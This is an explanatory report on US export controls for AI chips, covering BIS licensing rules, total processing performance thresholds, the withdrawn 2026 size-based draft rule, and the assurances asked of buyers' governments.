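# Export controls on large AI chip purchases: the role of the buyer's government and limits to allied countries

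## How the United States controls the export of AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the chips used to train and run large AI models. A seller needs a license, which is US government permission for a particular shipment or series of shipments, before it sends these chips to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Department of Commerce, grants or refuses licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses.

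The rules mostly concern the seller, the buyer and the destination. Some designs also ask the buyer's government for promises about the security and use of the chips, or reserve the largest purchases for allied countries. Two of the best-known designs were never put into practice. The Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule of early 2026, which would have licensed chip exports worldwide according to the size of the order, before it took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers, and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters instead follow older rules that BIS created in 2022 and 2023 and has amended since.

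### Reasons and history

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the controls in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic weapons, to analyze battlefield effects, and to track its citizens with AI surveillance tools. A year later, BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted such models in order to overtake the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

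This argument depends on the assumption that buyers cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. During the comment period, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. It narrowed one catch-all provision but kept the controls.

The first controls, of October 7, 2022, applied to China and, soon afterwards, Macau. They covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia could keep supplying Chinese customers with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections. On October 17, 2023, BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with performance density, roughly computing power per unit of chip area. To stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries, it also extended the license requirement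 from China to some 40 countries (lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, count 43). The requirement now also applied to buyers anywhere in the world with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left these earlier license requirements in place, according to *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (Mondaq, 2025).

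### Why a US rule can bind a sale between two foreign companies

A distributor in Singapore may need a US license to sell a server to a data center in Saudi Arabia, even if no American company signs the contract and the goods never enter the United States. This can be true even when a Taiwanese factory made the chips and a Taiwanese firm assembled the server, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the item itself, wherever it goes.

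The United States controls AI chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the act gives the government authority over exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments, so a chip rule can take effect on the day it is published.

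Goods of US origin remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever they are. For goods made abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to items made with US technology. *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in an edition from before the October 2023 changes, sets out the test for chips. The chip must be the immediate product of specified US technology or software, or be made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. Major components include any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The chip must also reach the performance limits on the US control list, and the seller must have "knowledge" that the chip, or a product containing it, is bound for a covered destination. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability,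 so a seller can meet this part of the test without having confirmed the destination.

Leading chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and production tools, so almost every advanced chip meets the manufacturing part of the test. The destination part used to matter more. It covered China and Macau in that edition, BIS widened it in October 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule formally made it worldwide. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach but scrapped most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

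The foreign direct product rule determines only whether the EAR apply to the Singapore distributor's server. The EAR can apply to an item anywhere in the world without requiring a license, so whether the distributor needs one depends on a further set of questions.

### What the item is

The exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalog of controlled goods in a supplement to part 774 of the EAR. Advanced chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Some servers also fall under another entry, for instance because they encrypt data, so in 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries to cover any items there that match the performance of a controlled chip.

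What puts a chip in 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance (TPP). The EAR define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor 2 is there because chip makers count one such step as two operations in their data sheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on: a chip usually performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the length makes the two comparable. If they still differ, the highest result counts.

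Nvidia's H100, in the version built for large servers, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit rate, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, gives the same TPP when multiplied by 8. Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high for calculations in which half the entries are zero, but the EAR exclude these. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar figure from TechCrunch, which calculated that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 per chip.

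Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with modern transistor technology. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table, which gives the October 2023 thresholds as described on Mondaq.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
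| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP threshold for 3A090.a. The density limits are meant to cover smaller chips, which a buyer could otherwise purchase in quantity and combine. A chip is exempt from 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers, though another entry may still cover it.

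Chipmakers can design chips that fall just below published thresholds. Nvidia built the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, slightly below the limits of 3A090.b. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 anyway, a requirement BIS can impose by letter without changing the list. TPP also doesn't measure memory performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads data from memory considerably faster, which is an advantage in running large models. BIS set a separate limit on memory bandwidth when it revised its policy toward China in January 2026.

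### Where it goes, who receives it and what it is for

The EAR sort destinations into country groups. A country can belong to several at once.

| Group | Basis of the list | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states on arms and dual-use goods, with a few exceptions | Matters for chip designers more than for buyers |
| A:5 | Close partners, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom | No license for the destination as such |
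| D:1 | Countries of national security concern, such as China, Russia and several Central Asian states | License |
| D:4 | Countries of concern over missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | License |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo | License, which also follows their companies abroad |

US rules can treat a country differently as a buyer of chips and as a maker of them. The October 2023 requirement covers countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless they are also in A:5 or in A:6, a second list of partners. Israel is in D:4 and A:6, so a shipment there needed no license under that rule. Under the November 2026 rule, a designer from an A:1 or A:5 country, or from Taiwan, can qualify as "authorized" to have advanced chips made without a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) specifically identifies Israel as a country whose designers cannot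 qualify.

The rules rely most on country group D:5, which has 22 countries by TechCrunch's count. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran and North Korea among them, along with Cambodia, Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua, which few people would consider rivals in AI. China here includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately.

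The exporter next checks who will receive the chips. Exporting an H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt requires a license, even though Germany is in A:5, because the requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions to which exports require a license wherever they are located. In October 2023, it added 13 entities to the list for their work on AI and advanced chips.

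A shipment can require a license because of its intended use alone. The EAR restrict shipments for weapons of mass destruction, for military intelligence and for supercomputers in embargoed countries if the seller has knowledge of the use. Renting out computing power does not fit these rules well, because the chips stay in the data center and the customer never owns them. In May 2025 BIS told sellers to treat a data center's plans to train AI models for companies from China or other embargoed countries as a warning sign. The November 2026 rule made large rentals to such companies a controlled use.

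### Exceptions and license decisions

If a license seems to be required, the exporter checks for a license exception, a standing permission that replaces the individual license when its conditions are met. Two exceptions exist for less sensitive chips. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) applies to shipments to Macau, D:5 countries and their companies. The exporter notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and waits 25 days for an answer, as lawyers explained on Mondaq (2024). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) split off the second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which requires no notice and applies to countries in D:1 and D:4 that are not also in D:5. Both exceptions require a written purchase order, and neither is available for destinations under broader US sanctions, such as Iran or Russia. Neither covers data-center chips that meet 3A090.a,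 such as the H100.

That buyer's supplier has to apply for a license. BIS reviews the application with other departments, under a policy it publishes in advance. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In a case-by-case review, they start from neither position. In October 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside D:5 and Macau, so on paper an application to supply a Saudi data center was likely to succeed. It set a presumption of denial for D:5, Macau and their companies elsewhere, and in April 2024 it moved weaker chips for those buyers to case-by-case review.

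In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case review of exports from the United States to users in China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200. The applicant must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers, and that the recipient screens its remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every shipment. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries, so the January rule treated the export of an H200 to Shanghai more favorably than the export of the same chip to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

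Outsiders cannot easily find out how often license applications succeed. One commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to publish how many applications it had approved, denied, returned without action or granted with restrictive conditions. BIS answered that the law generally requires it to keep such information confidential. A presumption of approval is therefore a statement of policy, and outsiders can seldom check whether decisions follow it. Even under that presumption, the seller must apply for a license and wait, and officials can attach conditions to it.

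## Licensing by the size of the order: the draft of early 2026

In early 2026 an American company could send H100s to a German-owned data center in Frankfurt without a license, as long as it knew of no forbidden use. The Commerce Department was then circulating a draft rule that would have required companies to get US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The requirements for buyers would have depended on how many chips they wanted. For the largest orders, the buyer's government would also have had to take part.

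The department never published the draft, so outsiders know its contents only through the press. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis worked from a document they had seen. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) relays Bloomberg's version, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a middle range between the same thresholds. The Reuters and Bloomberg versions are broadly similar but differ on points that would have mattered a great deal to buyers.

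### Two accounts of the draft

Bloomberg's thresholds refer to the GB300, Nvidia's latest AI product at the time. Reuters writes simply of "chips".

| Size of order | Reuters version | Bloomberg version |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | License possibly necessary even here. Exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that keeps them from joining a cluster (a large group of linked chips) | Fairly simple review, with some exemptions |
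| Middle range | Government-to-government assurances for firms that want up to 100,000 chips. Possible visits by US officials for installations of up to 200,000 | Clearance from the Commerce Department before the license application, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections |
| Largest orders | From 200,000 chips: foreign nations invest in US AI data centers or give security guarantees | Above 200,000 GB300s that one company owns in one country: the host government takes part. Only for allies that make strict security commitments and matching investments in US AI infrastructure |

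In the Reuters version, a German cloud company that wants 50,000 chips needs the German government to give the US government assurances. In the Bloomberg version, the company has to open its business to scrutiny by the Commerce Department and get clearance before it can apply for a license, but the German government need not get involved until the company owns more than 200,000 GB300s in Germany. The company can prepare disclosures by itself, but it can't make its government negotiate.

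Reuters gives no lower limit for the assurances. Taken literally, "up to 100,000 chips" includes a university's order for 50, which would make the simple treatment of small orders pointless. The assurance requirement more likely began at 1,000 chips, where the exemption ended. An order for 150,000 would probably have needed both assurances and visits, though Alper and Nellis don't say so.

The accounts of the largest orders are harder to reconcile. Reuters reported that the draft required investment *or* security guarantees, so a country with good enough guarantees could avoid investing. Bloomberg reported that it required both and allowed these orders only for allies. A friendly country without an alliance could therefore qualify under Reuters's version but not Bloomberg's. In Reuters's version, a firm that wants 100,000 chips already needs assurances from its government. The "security guarantees"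 at 200,000 must go further than those assurances, or the top step would add nothing for a country that declined to invest. TrendForce notes that the draft set no ratio for the matching investment, so a government could not have calculated in advance how much investment it would need.

The reporters may have seen different texts or picked out different passages from the same one. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 129 pages and was the sixth version BIS had produced. Eastland's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (2026), written for Bloomberg after the withdrawal, doesn't settle which explanation is right. It reports that approvals would have depended on several factors, including agreements between governments and the computing power each end user wanted.

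Under the draft, countries such as Russia that already could not get US AI chips would still have been unable to get them. The AI Diffusion Rule had restricted model weights, the numerical parameters that an AI system learns in training, but the document Reuters saw left them out.

### What counts as one order

A size threshold works only if officials know which chips to count toward it. Suppose a company wants 300,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell) and the strictest conditions begin at 200,000.

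Counting by shipment is the easiest method for officials but also the easiest to evade, because the company can place three orders of 100,000 GPUs. If officials instead add up its purchases over a calendar year, the company can buy half in December and half in January.

Counting by site has a similar weakness, because the company can build two data centers with 150,000 GPUs each and connect them by cable. BIS faced this problem in its November 2026 rule, which applies a threshold of 12 million TPP to the computing power that data centers provide to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The threshold covers "linked data centers" as well as single facilities, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Katten describes linked data centers as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

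If officials count purchases by company, two subsidiaries of the same parent could buy 150,000 GPUs each and be counted separately. Officials can respond by adding together the purchases of all companies with the same ultimate parent, which the November rule also uses to identify restricted customers. But this still misses two unrelated companies that buy 150,000 GPUs each and rent them all to the same tenant. To catch them, officials have to count the computing power each customer uses, whoever owns the chips. The seller then needs to know who its customers' customers are, and they may change after the chips arrive.

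If the limit applies to a country's total purchases, a company can't get around it by buying through subsidiaries there. The AI Diffusion Rule set such quotas for its middle tier. The company in the example could still put 150,000 GPUs in each of two neighboring countries and use them over the network. Larger buyers might also use up the quota before a smaller firm that had done nothing to evade the rules could buy its chips.

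Each of these methods can cover either new purchases or everything the buyer has installed. A limit on new purchases lets a patient buyer accumulate chips year after year. A limit on the installed total also counts earlier purchases and second-hand chips, but officials must find out which chips are still running. The buyer could also sell half of its GPUs to an investor and lease them back, which would lower the number it owns without changing the number it uses.

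The press accounts do not make clear which method BIS had chosen. Alper and Nellis write of "exports" at one threshold, "installations" at another and what "foreign firms" want at a third. Bloomberg's top threshold combines two of the methods by counting what one company owns in one country. Under that wording, a company could have bought 199,000 GB300s in each of five countries, almost a million in total, without reaching the top threshold. Neither Reuters nor the summaries of Bloomberg's report mention a rule for adding affiliates' purchases together.

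Bloomberg compared the threshold with a real project, according to TrendForce. Nscale, a British AI infrastructure company, was planning to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs at four sites in the United States and Europe. The comparison shows the scale of the threshold, but Nscale would probably have stayed below it. GPUs that go to an American site aren't exports to a foreign buyer's country, and the European sites would have reached the threshold only if nearly all the GPUs were in one country. Nscale would also own the computing power while Microsoft used it. If the rule counted GPUs by owner, Microsoft could rent from several companies like Nscale without any of them crossing the threshold.

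Small orders pose the same problem, since 200 buyers with 1,000 chips each have as many chips as one buyer with 200,000. The software condition in the Reuters version seems meant to address this. If the chips in one exempt order can't work with those in another, a buyer gains much less by splitting a large order into small ones.

### How large an installation of 200,000 GB300s would be

The size of the threshold depends on what "GB300" means. Wccftech's *The U.S. Could Soon Turn NVIDIA and AMD's AI Chips Into a* took it to mean a whole rack, but noted that Bloomberg had referred to GPUs. Nvidia's naming is confusing. "GB" stands for Grace Blackwell, after Nvidia's Grace processor and Blackwell GPUs. In Nvidia's specifications for the previous generation, the "GB200 Grace Blackwell Superchip" is a module with one Grace processor and two GPUs. The GB300 module has the same layout but uses two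 improved GPUs, which Nvidia calls Blackwell Ultra. According to Nvidia, a GB300 NVL72 rack contains 36 Grace processors and 72 GPUs.

An order for 200,000 GB300s could mean 200,000 GPUs, 200,000 modules containing 400,000 GPUs, or 200,000 racks containing 14.4 million GPUs. The last reading is implausible because the GPUs alone would draw about 20 gigawatts at Nvidia's maximum of 1,400 watts each. Even at the bottom of the scale, 1,000 racks would hold 72,000 GPUs, a purchase that officials would be unlikely to approve after only a simple review.

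The best reading of "GB300" is a single GPU. TrendForce and Tom's Hardware both write of "GB300 GPUs", and Bloomberg's comparison with Nscale is also in GPUs. Trade publications use the name loosely in the same sense. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Blackwell Ultra GB300 Amped With 288GB Of HBM3e* refers to 72 "GB300 chips" on the 36 superchips of a rack, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also counts 72 chips per rack. An official rule would still have needed a definition, because a lawyer could have cited Nvidia's product list to argue that the name means the two-GPU module, which would have doubled the threshold.

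Blackwell Ultra performs 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore

2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000.

The 8-bit rate of 5,000 trillion operations per second would give only 40,000. An installation of 200,000 GPUs thus has a TPP of

200,000 × 60,000 = 12 billion.

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this is equal to about 760,000 H100s. But the number of H100 equivalents depends on how the chips are compared. For work on 8-bit numbers, where the older chip is relatively stronger, the same installation is equal to only about 506,000 H100s. Nvidia advertises a 7.5-fold increase over the H100, which would make it equal to 1.5 million, but that figure divides the new chip's 4-bit rate by the old chip's 8-bit rate without adjusting for the length of the numbers. If a government wrote its limit in "H100 equivalents" without a formula, counts for the same installation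 could differ threefold.

The electricity is simpler to estimate:

200,000 × 1,400 watts = 280 megawatts.

The GPUs alone need at most 280 megawatts. If the other processors, the network and the cooling add half as much again, an assumption for illustration, the whole installation needs about 420 megawatts. With two GPUs in each GB300, all these totals double, to 24 billion TPP, about 1.5 million H100s by TPP and 560 megawatts for the GPUs.

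### Counting chips or computing power

A limit of 200,000 chips allows more computing power each time Nvidia releases a better chip. A limit of 12 billion TPP keeps the permitted computing power constant, so buyers reach it with fewer chips as the chips improve. The table shows both effects for three chip generations and for a hypothetical successor with twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra.

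| Chip | TPP per GPU | TPP of 200,000 GPUs | GPUs within 12 billion TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.2 billion | 760,000 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 8 billion | 300,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 12 billion | 200,000 |
| Imaginary successor | 120,000 | 24 billion | 100,000 |

The rule's effect would therefore depend on whether its thresholds counted chips or computing power, and news reports differ on this. Reuters refers to chips without naming a model. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the bottom threshold as 1,000 GB300s "or chips with equivalent computing capacity". If BIS had measured every threshold this way, buyers would have reached the limits with fewer chips as each new generation became more powerful. A plain count of chips would instead have let them buy more computing power within the same limits. Eastland's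 remark that approvals depended on the computing power each end user wanted fits Fudan's description better, but it isn't conclusive.

Both methods can go wrong. A plain count treats weak and strong processors as equal, which gives buyers a reason to choose the strongest chips. A manufacturer can also reduce an order on paper by packing more silicon into each product. Each Blackwell Ultra GPU already consists of two dies, separate pieces of silicon that work as one chip. TPP avoids these problems because it adds up the processing units however the manufacturer packages them.

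But a limit measured in TPP can become tighter even when a new chip is no better at a given task. SemiAnalysis notes that Blackwell Ultra is only as fast as its predecessor on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and improves only on 4-bit work and memory. But its TPP is 50 percent higher. A company that trains models with 8-bit numbers would reach a TPP limit with a third fewer chips and get a third less useful computing power from them. The better memory, which some buyers want most, doesn't count toward the limit.

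The November 2026 rule illustrates how quickly the number of chips allowed under a fixed TPP limit can fall. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s but only 200 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which is fewer than three racks. BIS would have to raise a TPP limit from time to time to allow the same number of new chips, whereas it would have to lower a limit on the number of chips to keep the computing power constant.

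In the same months, US officials were considering other ways to measure a limit for China. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) describes talks about a limit for each Chinese company, with AMD's comparable MI325 chips counting toward the same total. Counting chips works tolerably well when only a few similar chips are eligible. The license policy of January 2026 instead ties the limit to American sales, so it rises with the American market regardless of changes in the chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this policy would allow China the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s.

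### Security or bargaining power

The best argument for licensing by size is that it focuses officials on the purchases that matter most. A few hundred chips are enough for useful research, but nobody trains the largest models on so few. Installations of 200,000 GPUs are rare and would be difficult to hide because they draw hundreds of megawatts. Officials could examine these projects closely and approve small orders quickly. They would also learn from the license application who the customer is before the chips ship, including in countries where sellers don't currently need a license. If the buyer's government has given assurances, Washington can hold it responsible when chips disappear.

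Sellers might even benefit. Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals for* (2026) points out that a licensing system could slow sales but could also provide a structure for speeding them up. Investors seemed undecided, as shares of Nvidia and AMD fell when the news came out on March 5 and then rose again, with Nvidia closing up 0.2 percent and AMD down 1.3 percent. The effect on sales would have depended on how quickly BIS handled applications, and the draft would have added many more.

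Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration and is now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help the government deal with the diversion of chips to China and make the construction of the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure. But he called the license requirements "overly broad" because they applied globally, which he said raised concerns that the administration wanted to use them as leverage in negotiations with allies rather than for security.

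The draft's reported contents partly support both halves of his assessment. Monitoring, inspections and software against clustering are plausibly connected to diversion, but matching investment isn't. Money for a data center in Texas does nothing to stop someone from removing servers from one in Frankfurt. One could argue that the investment serves a broader security aim, which the AI Diffusion Rule shared, of keeping a large share of the world's computing power in the United States. But that rule left close allies free of most restrictions and never required them to invest. Alper and Nellis wrote that the draft would give the administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investments. The Commerce Department said that it was discussing how to formalize the approach of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had promised to invest in the United States.

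Khan objects to the rule's breadth, which leaves room for a narrower one. BIS could require licenses only where diversion is likely, or only above a high threshold, and still get much of the benefit he describes. Under a narrow rule, however, smugglers can move to another country where no license is required. The faster BIS can add countries to its list, the less this matters.

Fudan University's analysis criticizes the draft for its effect on buyers. It predicts that companies in the middle range would have had to reveal the purpose of their data centers, their tenants and even the architecture of their models. A cloud company might not get its chips if it refused, or might lose its customers' trust if it agreed. The analysis also argues that US inspections would turn data centers abroad into something close to American enclaves. Parts of this go beyond what the news agencies reported. Fudan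 infers the likely disclosures from older US programs for trusted buyers, and its suggestion that small buyers might have to accept location tracking is based on a bill in Congress, not on the draft. Cloud companies would still have faced the dilemma, because even the milder accounts include disclosing business activities to a foreign government.

### Review and withdrawal

The Commerce Department had been working on a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule since the spring of 2025. BIS announced in the government's published agenda of planned rules that it would rescind parts of the old rule and issue "a more streamlined framework", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On February 26, 2026, the replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", appeared on the website of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part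 of the White House budget office that collects other agencies' comments on new rules. The entry listed it as a final rule, the form in which an agency puts a rule into effect.

The draft's contents reached the press a week later, on March 5, and officials immediately began to distance themselves from it. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls or the administration's wish to encourage exports of American AI technology. Another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". But the draft was already in its sixth version, and Axios reported that it could not have left the Commerce Department without Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature.

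The Commerce Department confirmed that internal discussions were under way and denied only that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". An industry source nevertheless described the draft to Axios as "diffusion 2.0". The comparison is fair with respect to worldwide licensing, but the draft seems to have sorted buyers first by the size of their orders, whereas the earlier rule sorted them mainly by country.

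A source told Axios that the budget office had until March 12 to return the results of the review. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on March 13. The posting on the withdrawal gave no reason, and the department did not immediately answer a request for comment, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. An unnamed US official later said that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft" and that all the reported discussions had been preliminary, according to CNA.

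No official has publicly explained the decision. A former official told Reuters on the day of the withdrawal that it probably reflected different views within the administration about how to achieve AI supremacy and protect national security. This is an inference, but the White House official's objection eight days earlier makes it reasonable. The other agencies may also have found faults in the text, or chipmakers may have lobbied successfully, but no published evidence shows that either was decisive.

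On March 16, three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration invited American companies to form consortia and propose complete packages of AI technology for export, from chips to applications. Fudan University interprets the two events together as a sign of bargaining and a change of strategy within the administration, but it also stresses that they were separate initiatives. The export program carries out an executive order of July 2025. It would have fitted awkwardly with a rule that made exports harder, but this doesn't prove that the program displaced the rule.

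The official's phrase "remains a draft" left open the possibility that the plan would return. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* on a "cut-down" successor aimed at Chinese companies that use AI servers in other countries. The November 2026 rule followed this narrower plan. Holland & Knight describe it as replacing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement with more targeted controls. The new rule's worldwide threshold depends on how much computing power a data center provides to companies from embargoed countries, so a German company that buys 200,000 GB300s for European customers doesn't reach it.

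## What the buyer's government is asked to do

Suppose a French cloud company wants to build a data center in Portugal and fill it with American AI chips. If US officials want a government to take responsibility for the project, they could ask France or Portugal. France is the home government, since the company is headquartered there. French officials can find out who owns the company and question its directors. Portugal is the host government. Its customs officers see the servers arrive, its police can enter the building, and its grid operator knows how much electricity the building draws.

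One such case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that US agencies are investigating over possible export control violations. It sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia. Singapore can examine the company's books, but only Malaysia can count the servers in the Malaysian data centers. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Commerce Department agents and Singapore's law enforcement carried out a joint on-site check of the company. Singapore and Malaysia also said they were investigating whether servers or chips that passed through Malaysia had gone on to other destinations.

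### Which government each design involves

Bloomberg's account of the 2026 draft refers to the host government, so Portugal would have had to take part if the French company's order for chips in Portugal was large enough. Alper and Nellis report that "foreign firms" would have needed government-to-government assurances, but they don't say which government would have given them. "Foreign" refers to where a firm is based, which suggests France, but the assurances were supposed to concern chips in Portugal.

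An earlier program's official text had the same ambiguity. In October 2024, BIS created a validated end-user program for data centers that let approved operators receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS wrote that officials would consider whether the "host country" had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. It then wrote that an interested company's "national government" would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments to make these assurances. If a company builds abroad, these can be different governments. BIS probably meant the host, since its website mentioned assurances by the government of the country where the data center operates.

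Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the host country's quota limited how many chips could be installed there, and its government could raise the quota by making security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The location of a company's headquarters also determined which kind of standing approval it could apply for. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) adds the complication that one party may own the building, another may own the servers, a third may guard the site and a fourth may use the computing power, and each can come from a different country.

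The November 2026 rule doesn't require any government to promise anything. But when BIS reviews license applications for five countries with a higher risk of diversion (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), it considers the host government's export controls. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the license requirement for these countries if the supplier files monthly reports.

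The host government is the better choice if the main worry is that someone will remove the chips from the data center. The home government is better placed to discover that the buyer has a Chinese parent company. US officials could ask both, but then they would have to negotiate with two governments over one data center.

### What a company can promise without its government

Until 1996, US export rules had a separate section for supercomputers. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), replaced it with four tiers of countries. For the third tier, which included China, India, Pakistan and the Middle East, every computer above 7,000 million theoretical operations per second needed a license. The limit was 2,000 million for military users and weapons programs. Officials could attach safeguard conditions to a license.

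BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the standard conditions for such buyers. The buyer signed a plan in which it promised to

- use the computer only for approved activities, and never for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles that could deliver them
- neither reexport the computer nor transfer it within the country without BIS's written permission
- not combine it with other equipment or upgrade it to increase its performance without permission
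- monitor it around the clock and keep usage logs for at least two years
- let US officials inspect the computer on short notice, analyze the programs on it and check who had used it
- give nobody remote access to its computing power unless BIS had authorized it.

For most commercial buyers, BIS required only a certification. The plan requirement remained in the EAR after the supercomputer era, and it still appeared in the August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations.

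These promises cover most of what US officials now worry about with AI chips, including remote access, and the buyer made them without any government's signature. A government could hardly make the wording much stricter, but it could make the promises more reliable. A company may go bankrupt, and its creditors may sell the servers. It can invite American inspectors but can't issue them visas. And a company set up for a single project may not care about losing access to American goods afterwards, whereas a government will usually want more chips in a few years.

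### Six forms of involvement, from weakest to strongest

The smallest role for the buyer's government is to certify who the buyer is. For some US licenses for exports to China, the exporter needs a document from the Chinese trade ministry that identifies the end user, long called the End-User Certificate and now the End-User Statement. The exporter then has more than the buyer's word about its identity, and US officials have an office to contact if they have doubts. But in guidance from 2004, BIS told exporters that the Chinese government did not issue certificates for companies that were not Chinese legal entities. For those buyers, the exporter had to submit form BIS-711, a statement by the buyer rather than the government. If a certificate turns out to be false, BIS can punish the company and stop trusting the ministry's documents, but the ministry can always claim that the company deceived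 it too.

A promise to prevent reexport goes further. Import certificates, which several governments issued for Western technology during and after the Cold War, served this purpose. The importer promised its own government to bring the goods into the country and not to send them elsewhere without approval, and the government confirmed this to the exporter. An importer who broke the promise could then face penalties at home as well as in the United States. The Bureau of Export Administration listed certificates from India, Poland, Hungary and other countries among the supporting documents for computer exports. In 1996 it allowed exporters to keep these documents on file instead of submitting them with the application, so officials had to request any certificate they wanted to read. If the importer's government did nothing about a diverted computer, the main sanction was to refuse the next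 license.

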